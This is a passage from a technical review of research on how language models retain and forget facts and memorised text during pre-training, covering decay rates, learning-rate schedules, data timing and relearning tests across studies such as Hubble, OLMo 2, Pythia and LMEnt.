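retention at t₂ ≈ retention at t₁ − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps since the peak. The decay constant, a, is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. For passages repeated word for word, a was 0.25 in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens. The model therefore lost a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

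The paper writes "log" without a base, but its other results show that the base is 10. It reports that the line reaches zero when the log of the number of tokens is 11.02. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. With a natural logarithm, it would be 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch. In base 10, retention on the line is 60% after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

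Chang and colleagues use the zero point to explain why language models know so little about obscure subjects. If a fact appears less often than once every 105 billion tokens, the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, so the gains never accumulate enough to produce a correct answer. The learnability threshold is their term for the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact.

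The figure of 105 billion tokens is an extrapolation, since 1,500 steps cover only about 6 billion. It also depends on Chang and colleagues' choice to fit a straight line, which must eventually reach zero. A curve that flattens out might fit the same 1,500 steps and never reach zero, and the power law they use to describe forgetting would be such a curve.

### Wording, batch size and learning rate

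The table shows the decay constants for the same 7-billion-parameter model. Higher numbers mean faster forgetting.

| Test sentence | Identical words, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrases, batch of 2,048 | Identical words, batch of 128 | Paraphrases, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

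In the larger batches, the model forgot paraphrased passages a little more slowly than identically repeated ones. Identical repetition produced larger gains at first, but the two groups were about level by step 2,000. Paraphrasing had no such advantage in the smaller batches, and the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster on two of the three tests. These results are only weak evidence that varied wording protects a fact from later training, which fits O'Neill's finding that how a model learned a fact had no clear effect on retention.

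Smaller batches sped up forgetting. On the test with copied sentences, the line reached zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion, a 37-fold difference. Most of this difference comes from the number of weight updates, because a model with batches one-sixteenth the size makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text. Measured in updates, the drop was smaller, from about 25,000 to about 11,000.

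The learning rate also affected forgetting. A version of the model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens forgot identical passages more slowly, with a decay constant of 0.20 on copied sentences, but its learning rate was less than half as high. When Chang and colleagues gave the early, middle and late versions the same constant learning rate, the late version no longer forgot more slowly, so longer pre-training did not in itself improve retention. Cao and colleagues had found that longer pre-training did improve retention, but they tested facts presented in repeated cycles.

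### Text confined to one part of a run

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to study what happens to a document from the start of a long run, which a 2,500-step experiment can't show. Each of the models they used to test timing has 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens in 48,000 steps. The researchers inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions, which made up 0.08% of the tokens. They assigned each text at random to appear between 0 and 256 times.

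One model had these copies spread over the whole run, and six others had them all within one half or one quarter of it. The models trained on the same inserted texts, so only the timing differed. Chronological runs on web text can't isolate timing this way, because each year's pages also cover different subjects.

Wei and colleagues tested the four models with quarter-length windows every 2,000 steps, using texts that had 256 copies in the training data. They measured the likelihood the models assigned to Wikipedia passages and checked whether the models ranked a sentence from the training data above a paraphrase of it. Both scores rose while copies were being added, peaked once the last one had appeared, and then fell.

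The model trained on every copy of the inserted texts in the first quarter of the run had not memorized them by the end. The model trained on every copy in the last quarter had memorized more than the model trained on copies spread throughout the run. The last-quarter copies were closer together as well as more recent, since a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 47 steps in a quarter-length window and once every 190 steps over the full run.

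Wei and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same texts inserted in both runs. The model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less at the same number of copies. In that run, a text inserted 256 times appeared about every 930 steps, which left more time for forgetting between exposures.

They conclude that developers should place sensitive text early in training. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) tentatively recommend the middle instead, because the models they observed more consistently kept examples memorized early.

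### A coin flip for each pair of documents

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure much more precisely, to find out whether someone could tell from a finished model that a given document was in its training data. They used OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final stage, during which the learning rate fell linearly to zero.

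The institute had released the model and the exact order of its training data, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat the final stage with a few documents replaced. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and how well the model predicted them before the stage began. They randomly chose one document from each pair to put into the training data. The control was the institute's original run, which contained neither document in any pair.

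The researchers measured the difference in each document's average log-likelihood per token between the two models, then subtracted the same difference for a partner document left out of training. This subtraction is needed because training on some documents also raises the likelihood of similar ones. Research papers from the online archive arXiv gained 0.042 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token even when they were not in the training data, and training on a particular arXiv paper added only another 0.023.

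The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents, with one document in each pair appearing once in training and the other not at all. The researchers had searched the earlier training data for these documents and removed any with a verbatim overlap of 40 words or more. By the end of the stage, one exposure had raised a document's log probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token, making each token about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, the trained document had gained more than its partner.

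Banaei and colleagues then scored the documents at 24 checkpoints. Before a document's insertion, its average gain was almost exactly zero. Afterwards it jumped and then declined:

| Updates since insertion | Share of the peak gain that remained |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 19% |

These figures probably overstate retention. The checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so the first measurement came 495 updates after insertion on average, by which time some of the gain had already been lost. The rows also cover different documents, because only documents from the first half of the stage could be followed by 12,000 more updates.

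The decline is roughly 50 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training, about twice as steep as in Chang and colleagues' results. The late first measurement could explain most of this difference. On Chang and colleagues' line, about half of the gain disappears within 495 updates. If the same happened here, the true peak was about twice the measured one and the true slope was about 25 points, which matches their result. The match may be partly luck, since the studies used different models, tests and learning rates.

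Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant. On average, 89% of the remaining effect survived. The effects on individual pairs changed more, and their values before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32.

### How annealing hides forgetting

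A test of the finished model alone would have missed nearly all of this forgetting. Documents from the beginning of the stage ended up with about the same gain as documents from the end. The reason is that the learning rate was much higher at the beginning, so an early exposure had a larger effect and the model then lost more of it:

| | Inserted before update 4,000 | Inserted after update 20,000 |
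|---|---|---|
| Peak gain, in nats per token | 0.0843 | 0.0217 |
| Share of the peak kept | 21% | 82% |
| Gain at the end | 0.0177 | 0.0178 |

The peak was about four times as high for the early documents, but the late ones kept about four times as large a share of theirs, so both groups ended at about the same level. Suppose the learning rate had stayed constant and both groups had peaked at 0.08. If each group had kept the same share as before, the early documents would have ended at 0.017 and the late ones at 0.066. The real gap would probably be even wider, because the later updates would also have been larger and would have erased more of the early gain.

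The cancellation is incomplete. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final gain rose by 0.00036 nats for every 1,000 updates later that a document appeared. Between updates 2,000 and 20,000, this adds up to about 0.0065 nats, nearly a third of the average gain. Banaei and colleagues describe the result as flat to slightly increasing. The rise is small compared with the fourfold difference in peaks, but later documents had a modest advantage until the learning rate came close to zero.

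A document's position in pre-training determines both the learning rate and the data around it, so inserting documents at known points in a single run can't fully separate their effects. A second run with a different learning-rate schedule could separate them.

### Why timing mattered more in Hubble

Wei and colleagues' finished models retained much more of the text inserted late in training than of the text inserted early, while timing made little difference to the final result in the OLMo 2 experiment. Both studies found forgetting after the exposures ended, so their results differ only in how much timing affects what the finished model retains.

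The learning rate schedules are a plausible explanation. Hubble's rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004, while the rate in the OLMo 2 stage fell to zero. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides some evidence that the schedule matters. It reports ten experiments run at once in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose learning rate stayed roughly constant for the first 90,000 of 100,000 steps. One experiment added random noise to the numerical representation of some training text and later tested whether the model still showed traces of it. Noise added later was easier to detect, as one would expect when the learning rate does not fall and weaken the effect of later exposures.

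But Hubble's learning-rate schedule also weakened late exposures. Calculated from the cosine formula, the average learning rate in the last quarter of training was about a sixth of the average in the first quarter. The model still retained more of the text it saw late, so the schedule is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

The number of copies is a better explanation. Cancellation requires early text to gain several times as much as late text, which is impossible once a model has nearly memorized a text. Banaei and colleagues found that the gain grew in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.73 nats per token at 32 copies. At the same rate, 256 copies would give 5.8 nats. But the gain can't exceed the model's starting loss, and Bordt and Pawelczyk's baseline model had an average loss of only 2.6 nats on ordinary text.

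In a hypothetical case where 256 late copies raise a passage's log probability by 2 nats per token, about 1.6 nats would remain if the passage kept the same share of its gain as late text did in the OLMo 2 experiment. Early copies would need to raise it by about 8 nats to end with the same gain, but they can raise it by no more than 2.6, which would leave about 0.5. A limit on the peak gain could therefore turn a tie into a large advantage for late text.

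The stage of training may have contributed too. The Hubble model started from random weights and saw the first-quarter texts early in training, while OLMo 2 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before its insertions. Chang and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo model still learned and forgot erratically after 168 billion tokens, more than the whole Hubble timing run used. Hubble also trained for at least 36,000 updates after the early texts, compared with fewer than 24,000 in the OLMo 2 stage. These differences could explain why the first-quarter scores were so low, but Hubble's scores also fell after insertions in later quarters.

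Finally, the studies differed in how small a memory effect they could detect. Banaei and colleagues could detect an average gain of 0.02 nats because they had thousands of matched pairs and a nearly identical control model. Many of Hubble's tests check whether a model picks or writes the right answer, and a change that small would rarely affect the result. The same effect could therefore count as a gain in Banaei and colleagues' study and as no memorization in Hubble.

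Another of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments suggests that early text can have a lasting effect on a model trained from scratch. They inserted test questions with their answers between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens into the run. After another 150 billion tokens, questions inserted 144 times still had a statistically significant effect. So did questions inserted four times, but questions inserted an intermediate number of times did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start, which would make the result less reliable.

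Both studies varied the number of copies, but neither tested whether a limit on memorization explains the gap between early and late text. That is still the most likely explanation, but it hasn't been established. Hubble's models are public and were trained on some passages only once. Measuring the likelihood that the early and late models assign to those passages would show whether the gap shrinks when there is only one copy.

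### From likelihood to recall

Banaei and colleagues measured the likelihood of whole documents, in which most tokens carry no particular fact. Part of the gain in likelihood came from the exact form of the text. They trained the model on some papers in LaTeX, a markup language scientists often write in, and tested it on text extracted from the PDF versions. On the PDF text, the gain was only 35% as large, with a confidence interval from 10% to 53%. The study's figures for forgetting therefore measure how well the model remembers a text, and much of that memory may have little to do with the text's content.

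Chang and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge of facts, since they measured the probability of a short answer at the end of a sentence. But they didn't have the models write their own answers, so their decay constants describe how quickly an answer's probability falls, not when a model stops giving that answer.

Wei and colleagues tested recall using biographies of invented people. They gave the model part of a biography, or only the person's name, and asked it to choose or write a missing detail. Success depended heavily on the prompt. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography and the prompt included most of it, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens got nearly 100% of the details right. It did much worse when given only the name.

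The wording of the copies also affected recall. Wei and colleagues trained another model of this size on paraphrased biographies. When the prompt contained the rest of the biography, it chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on identical copies. But when the prompt contained only the name and there had been many copies, training on paraphrases worked better than training on identical copies. Varied wording seems to help a model connect a fact with a person, although Chang and colleagues found that it had little effect on how fast the gain decays. The benefit depended on model size, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't write the missing details.

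Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the data during training to find out how many exposures recall requires. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented passages and had a language model write 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the average probability of the right answers to 16 questions. If the average was more than 5% below its target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps. If the average was more than 5% above the target, the program halved the number. The target rose steadily from zero to 0.08.

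The measured probability followed the target, with a lot of noise, and ended at 0.05. The model then answered only 25% of the factual questions correctly, though Bordt and Pawelczyk call this successful acquisition. The shortfall may be partly because, by the last two-fifths of the run, the program could add or remove only 64 paraphrases at a time.

Even this partial recall took 26 million inserted tokens, or about 6.5 million for each passage. If a paraphrase has 500 tokens, each passage appeared about 13,000 times, or once every eight steps. Chang and colleagues estimate that a model can build up knowledge of a fact that recurs once every 20,000 steps, but these results suggest that answering questions about it requires far more frequent exposure.

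The 26 million tokens are not a minimum, however. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that a model may learn less from text generated by a small language model than from natural text, and that the number of insertions varied during the run. The target also kept rising, so most of the exposures may have raised the probability of the answers rather than made up for forgetting. Holding the target constant from halfway through a run would show how much repetition a model needs just to retain what it has learned.

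## Observations of ordinary training runs

Researchers can also study forgetting in training runs that they haven't altered by inserting documents, as long as the developers have published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. These studies cover far more text than an experiment with invented passages, but researchers don't control when or how often a given fact appears.

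### Memorized text in the Pythia models

The best-known evidence that order matters little comes from Pythia, a family of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and the developers published the exact order of the data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) expected a model to memorize more of the text it saw late in training.

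To test whether a sequence's position in training affects memorization, Biderman and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, gave the model the first 32, and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512 and compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the counts fit the distribution very closely. They concluded that memorized text was spread evenly across training, and that developers can't prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end.

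This result rules out a model that can recite only what it saw recently, but it does not rule out a smaller effect of order. Suppose a batch contains eight memorized sequences on average. If the rate climbed from zero at the start of training to twice the average at the end, the variance of the counts would be about 29 instead of 8, and the fit would be poor. If the rate climbed only from 10% below the average to 10% above it, the variance would be 8.2, which is hard to distinguish from 8.

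Repeated text makes the test weaker still. If a passage has 20 copies at random places in the data, the last copy comes, on average, 95% of the way through training. The model can recite the passage at the end even if it forgets quickly, and all 20 copies count as memorized, including the earliest. The Pythia models that were trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates showed the same even pattern. But that version was smaller, so training made about one and a half passes over it and used much of the text twice.

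The test is also a weak measure of factual knowledge. A model can correctly answer where someone was born without being able to reproduce any sentence about it, and it can reproduce a software licence that contains no facts of interest. Biderman and colleagues tested facts more directly with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy was higher when more training sequences mentioned the people and things in a question, but this correlation appeared only after 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The experiment examined frequency and didn't compare facts seen early in training with those seen late.

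### Smaller effects in the same models

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, looked for an effect of order in the Pythia models with a more sensitive measure. They used likelihood instead of exact recitation, and a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

effect of training on a batch = change in the batch's log-likelihood − change in the log-likelihood of held-out text

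Both changes are measured from just before the model trains on the batch to some later checkpoint. Suppose the average log probability per token rises from −2.50 to −2.40 in the batch, and from −2.52 to −2.43 in text the model never trains on. The batch gains 0.10, but 0.09 of that is general improvement, so training on the batch itself accounts for only 0.01.

With this measure, Lesci and colleagues found that a batch's position in training and the learning rate considerably affect how strongly the model memorizes the batch. Larger models memorized more strongly and for longer. The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved at the same pace on the batch and the held-out text, which is reasonable when the data are shuffled.

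The two Pythia results are compatible. A small rise in likelihood rarely changes whether a model reproduces 32 tokens in a row exactly, so training order can affect how much of an average text a model retains without changing which texts it can recite.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied why Pythia models can recite some texts after one exposure while others need many. At each checkpoint they simulated a training step and split its effect on a memorized sequence into three factors:

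change in loss = −(sensitivity of the sequence) × (size of the update) × cos(angle between them)

Sensitivity is how much the sequence's loss changes when the weights change. The cosine is positive if the update helps the model predict the sequence, negative if it hurts, and zero if it makes no difference.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, from about step 256, updates from other training data worked against memorized sequences that appeared more than five times in the corpus. These sequences therefore needed repetition to stay memorized. For memorized sequences with five copies or fewer, the average cosine was close to zero, so the rest of training hardly affected them. In the matrix memory, such sequences would correspond to keys almost at right angles to all the others.

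This explains how rare text can survive but not which rare text does, because the cosine was also near zero for rare sequences that the model had not memorized. For memorized sequences, an update from the sequence itself lined up better with what the model needed to predict it, with a cosine of about 0.25, compared with 0.18 for those not memorized. Each group had only 32 sequences, and the simulated steps left out the optimizer's momentum.

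The same study suggests that much memorized text is easy to predict. By step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually memorize. A sequence that occurs only once in the training data would probably not have appeared by then, so the model must have predicted much of the rare text from general patterns or similar passages.

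### Text that a model recites, loses and recites again

In 2024, Leybzon and Kervadec followed individual texts through the training of OLMo 7B. They tested 112 checkpoints on about 1.2 million sequences from the training data, using the same kind of test as the Pythia study. The final model recited 26,423 of the sequences, or 2.2%. Checkpoints from the first 6% of training had already recited half of those.

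The study reports high memorization early in training and at the end. Of the sequences the final model could recite, the number a checkpoint could recite grew by about 666 per checkpoint in the first fifth of training and by 87 per checkpoint after that. It jumped by 4,177 at the last checkpoint.

That final jump comes mainly from how Leybzon and Kervadec chose the sequences. If a model's ability to recite a text fluctuates, picking the texts it can recite at one checkpoint will always produce an apparent jump there. When they repeated the analysis with the checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, the jump moved to that checkpoint. It recited 4,722 sequences that the previous one had not, and the next checkpoint lost 4,538. They acknowledge that the last checkpoint isn't special, so the jump isn't evidence that models memorize more at the end of training.

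The fluctuation is real, as many of the sequences went through 15 to 20 separate periods of being memorized. Of the 4,722 that the model gained at the three-quarter mark, all but 129 had been memorized at some earlier checkpoint. Few of the sequences had duplicates in the sample, and Leybzon and Kervadec could not explain how a model regains a text without seeing it again.

One possible explanation is that these texts are close to the limit of what the model can recite. If two candidates for a token are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks. A different choice near the beginning alters everything the model writes afterwards, so even a completely different continuation need not mean a large loss. The test is so sensitive that Eichin and colleagues failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences on an existing list of text that Pythia had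 memorized, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

The model also retained most of the text it memorized early. The first trained checkpoint could reproduce 3,096 sequences, and the final model could no longer reproduce 188 of them. Leybzon and Kervadec describe such text as "crystallized" in the weights. But they didn't know the order of OLMo's training data, so they could not tell whether the model had been trained on these sequences before that first checkpoint.

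A rough calculation suggests that the model had not seen most of the 3,096 sequences by the first checkpoint, which came after 0.9% of training. If the data were in random order, about 11,000 of the sampled sequences would have appeared by then. For all 3,096 to be among them, the model would have had to memorize 28% of the sampled sequences it had seen, although it could recite only 2% of the whole sample at the end. Most of the 3,096 were probably boilerplate or other predictable text, which the model would retain no matter when it appeared in training, because ordinary training keeps reinforcing the same patterns.

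Leybzon and Kervadec found similar trends in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They believed its learning rate had stayed constant, so they took the similarity as a sign that OLMo's falling learning rate did not cause the trends. But according to the settings Biderman and colleagues published, Pythia's learning rate rose briefly and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The comparison therefore can't rule out an effect of the learning rate.

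### When a model gains and loses facts

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tracked facts instead of exact text. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and linked each mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect mentions such as "the team", to an identifier. They could then look up every training step in which a fact's subject and answer appeared together.

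The largest model was tested every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about real people, places and works. A fact counted as learned if the model got it wrong on one test and right on the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. The model both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. It forgot about 5% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times, and it learned 8% of those whose subject and answer appeared together one to ten times.

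This doesn't show that repetition makes a fact easier to forget, because a model can only forget facts it has learned, and it learns far more of the frequent ones. Suppose a model has learned 600 of 1,000 frequent facts and forgets 50, and has learned 40 of 1,000 rare facts and forgets 20. It has forgotten 5% of all the frequent facts and 2% of all the rare ones, but about 8% of the frequent facts it had learned and half of the rare ones. Gottesman and colleagues' percentages appear to be shares of all the facts in each group, like the 5% and 2% here.

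They also counted only facts that appeared in the training data between the two tests. The forgetting they observed therefore happened despite recent training on the fact, unlike the loss of a fact that stops appearing. Some of it may be the same fluctuation that Leybzon and Kervadec saw, since a small change in probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. The peak varied with the type of fact, coming between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning doesn't follow the learning rate. Alternatively, the lower rate may have reduced the disturbance from each new batch, which let the model answer questions about facts it had partly learned earlier.

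### Why perplexity misses lost facts

Developers usually follow a training run through its loss or perplexity. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether these measures would reveal forgetting. They trained GPT-2 XL on 490 million tokens, then measured the finished model's perplexity on samples of the training data, from the earliest to the latest, and found that it was about the same throughout. This is weak evidence against forgetting, because an average perplexity of about 300 means the model had learned little that it could forget.

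In a larger experiment, the smaller GPT-2 trained on 13 billion tokens from the Pile and then on 49 billion from SlimPajama, another general text collection. Its perplexity on the Pile text kept falling during the second stage, as if it had forgotten nothing.

Liao and colleagues then picked names that were common in the Pile text but rarer in SlimPajama. In one test, they gave the model the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it wrote. In another, they gave it 32 tokens ending with the name and measured how much of the original continuation it reproduced. Both scores dropped when the data changed, then recovered slowly. Perplexity on the same passages recovered more easily.

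A model's perplexity can improve even as it loses a fact. In a hypothetical passage of 100 tokens, the only fact is the name of a city, which is one token. If the probability the model gives that token falls from 50% to 1%, the loss on it rises by 3.9. But if the model also gets slightly better at English, and the loss on each of the other 99 tokens falls by 0.05, their total loss falls by about 5.0. The average loss then goes down, and perplexity improves by about 1%.

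The effect on perplexity is convincing, but the tests on names are weaker evidence of how much a good model forgets. In a later run on a shuffled mix of the two collections, GPT-2 produced the missing name in 0.5% of cases, and in 1.4% right after training on the test passages again. Scores this close to zero leave little room to measure a loss. The names in the two-stage experiment were also rarer in the second collection by design, so that experiment resembles continued pre-training more than shuffled pre-training.

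In another experiment, Liao and colleagues used data from the same source throughout. They trained a model for one epoch, gave it several extra epochs on selected passages, and then resumed ordinary training. Scores on those passages fell sharply, so a model can forget without any change in the kind of text it is trained on. But the extra epochs had raised the scores well above their usual level, so ordinary training alone would not produce such a steep drop.

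### Testing the finished model on its own training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also ran finished models over their training data in order. They call the result a training re-evaluation curve:

L(t) = loss of the final model on the batch from step t

Because the data are shuffled, batches from different parts of the run are equally difficult on average. A low point in the curve therefore marks a stretch of training whose data the final model retains unusually well. Bergsma and colleagues examined about 600 of these curves, from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

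The clearest case is a model with 610 million parameters whose learning rate stayed at its peak for the first 70% of training and then dropped to a hundredth of its peak. The final model did best on text from just before the drop, even though the loss on new text fell steadily afterward. Text from after the drop changed the weights too little for the model to remember it well. Earlier text had made larger changes, but further training at the full rate disturbed them.

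To test whether the curve shows where to put valuable data, they trained ten more models. Each received 5 billion tokens of text rich in computer code in a different tenth of training, and 45 billion tokens of general text in the rest. The model that received the code-rich text at the low point of the curve had the lowest loss on new text of that kind. Repeating the ten runs with each of two other learning-rate schedules gave the same result. When the learning rate fell in a straight line to zero, the low point came slightly before the end of training.

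Part of the explanation is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, one step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ. The share of the final weights that comes from the update at step i is then

c(i) = η(i)λ × (1 − η(i+1)λ) × … × (1 − η(T)λ)

Suppose that at the peak learning rate this shrinkage reduces an old update to 37% of its size over a fifth of the run. An update from halfway through training then counts 37% as much as one from just before the drop. An update from a tenth of the way through counts 5% as much, and one from after the drop counts 1% as much.

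These shares alone don't predict the curves, so Bergsma and colleagues added a factor that further reduces the influence of early updates, which can become less useful as the rest of the model changes. Position mattered less in models trained on more tokens per parameter, so it may make little difference in small models trained for a very long time.

The curves measure how well a model retains text in general, and the placement tests measure how well it predicts new code-rich text. Neither measures recall of a fact, but they give a reason to expect that a fact is most likely to be kept if it appears when the learning rate is still high but will soon fall.

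### Adding up the learning rate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, tested this idea on individual items. Their model, with 4 billion parameters, works as a search index. Given a query such as "nyt connections", it produces a two-token code that stands for one of 201 million web pages. It learns from pairs of queries and pages in random order. For each pair, Xu and colleagues added up the learning rates of all the steps that came after its last exposure:

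Λ = η(t+1) + η(t+2) + … + η(T)

In the first training round on the full set of pages, the right page stayed among the model's top ten answers when Λ was at most about 0.29. The model had half forgotten a pair when Λ reached about 0.42, and had forgotten it once Λ exceeded about 0.56.

The number of steps is a poor substitute for Λ. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak of 0.0001, a pair would have been half forgotten after 4,200 steps. The table compares two pairs that are each followed by 5,900 steps.

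| | Constant peak rate | Falling rate near the end of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps after the exposure | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Average learning rate | 0.0001 | about 0.00005 |
| Λ | 0.59 | about 0.30 |
| Prediction from the thresholds | forgotten | mostly retained |

For the real pairs from the third round, shown in the right-hand column, the model ranked the correct page first 88% of the time, about as often as for pairs it saw later. But Xu and colleagues had deliberately put popular pairs into that part of the run, which raises the figure. Among pairs placed at random, the model ranked the correct page first for 45% of those it saw while the rate was falling and 30% of those it saw before. When they sampled pairs in proportion to clicks, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Popular pairs may depend less on timing because the model had already seen them in earlier rounds.

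Λ works better than a count of steps because the optimizer moves the weights at each step by an amount that is roughly proportional to the learning rate and depends little on batch size. In a smaller model, Xu and colleagues varied the batch size from half to four times the original and scaled the learning rate to match. At every batch size, the model kept 67% to 72% of what it had gained on the first token of the code between the same two values of Λ. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that smaller batches speed up forgetting.

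The training used no weight decay, so shrinking weights can't explain the loss. Even a typical weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a pair's contribution by only about 4% by the time Λ reached 0.42. Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, because when Xu and colleagues compared pairs with equal amounts of later training, a model with 32 million pages had gained as much on the first token of the code as one with 8 million. That leaves interference from later updates as the main cause.

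The learning rate at the time of exposure also matters. In the fourth round, Xu and colleagues trained two versions on the same pairs in the same order. For one group of pairs, Λ was about 0.45 in both versions, but one version was trained on them at 79% of the peak rate and the other at 35%. Accuracy on these pairs rose by 6.2 percentage points in the version with the higher rate and by 0.3 in the other.

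Low learning rates at the end of a run can also help a model use what it learned earlier. Checkpoints from the middle of the first round ranked the right page first for 57% to 61% of searches in a development set, compared with 64% once the learning rate had fallen. A similar effect could explain the late gains in Gottesman and colleagues' model.

A query and its page form an arbitrary pair, much like a person and a birthplace, so the general pattern probably applies to facts, but the thresholds are much less likely to. This model trained only on such pairs, about 16,000 per step, and they all competed for the same kind of answer. The thresholds also concern the top ten answers, while recalling a fact requires the right answer to rank first. In related experiments, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters lost half their gain in first-place accuracy by the time Λ reached 0.04 to 0.12.

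The thresholds could be very misleading for a model like Fabre and colleagues' ordered web model. At its peak learning rate of 0.001, the learning rate summed over the 75,000 steps for one year of web text is 75, almost 180 times the value at which a page pair is half forgotten. The model could still answer some questions about earlier years, presumably because later web pages repeated the facts.

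### What one run can't separate

A high learning rate early in a run can nearly cancel out the effect of more training afterwards, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. A flat result from a single run can therefore hide a lot of forgetting. Comparing two schedules, as in Xu and colleagues' fourth round, could help reveal it.

Repetition causes a different problem, because a repeated fact has no single position in the training order. The effect of frequency can also look like an effect of the fact's age. Fabre and colleagues' shuffled model did better on older facts, which had probably appeared in more of its training text. Counting appearances doesn't distinguish clear statements from vague references. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together more than 1,000 times in LMEnt, those the model got right were more likely to come from passages that named both explicitly.

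Predictable text causes the most trouble in tests of recitation, because a model can produce it without having seen it. Lesci and colleagues' comparison with held-out text removes this effect from averages, but it can't show which individual facts the model learned from a particular document.

LMEnt's index could support a more direct test because it identifies facts that appear only once and the training step at which each appears. Researchers could test the model on each fact just before that step, just after it and at the end of training, then repeat the run with a different learning-rate schedule. This would let them measure forgetting without inventing any facts.

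## Tests of whether forgotten facts are erased or hidden

A model that answers a question wrongly may no longer store the fact, or it may store the fact but rank another answer higher. A developer may be able to bring back a hidden fact without the original text, but has to teach an erased one again. Hidden facts can also be a privacy risk, since someone might still extract them after the model stops stating them.

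To show that a fact is hidden, researchers have to recover it without giving the model the answer. Suppose a model stops giving Lyon as Ana Brel's birthplace. If training it on other people's birthplaces makes it answer Lyon again, the answer must have come from the weights, since nothing in the new training mentioned Ana. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the fact was erased, because a different method might have recovered it.

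### Likelihood and relearning

The simplest test compares the likelihood of a forgotten text with that of similar text the model never trained on. O'Neill's model kept 69% of the likelihood gain for facts it could no longer use. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) describes an earlier version of this test with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The model trained on random sequences of words, then on news sentences until it could no longer reproduce the random sequences. It still gave those sequences a higher likelihood than random sequences it had never trained on. But it became much worse at distinguishing them from new ordinary sentences, because training on news had made ordinary sentences more likely. The test therefore needs comparison text of the same kind as the forgotten text.

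As the example of Ana Brel's birthplace showed, a raised likelihood doesn't mean the model can still give the right answer. Another test is to teach the fact again and see whether the model learns it faster than a new fact. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory this way in 1885 and called the difference savings. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network showed savings when it relearned the "ones". Because this test teaches the model the fact, it needs a control that has never learned the fact but is equally familiar with the names and answers.

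Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a control with Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented facts, for example that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium". Some copies of the model learned the fact, while others saw the name and the answer only in separate sentences. All copies then trained on the same stream of new facts for 100 steps before Zhou taught them the original fact.

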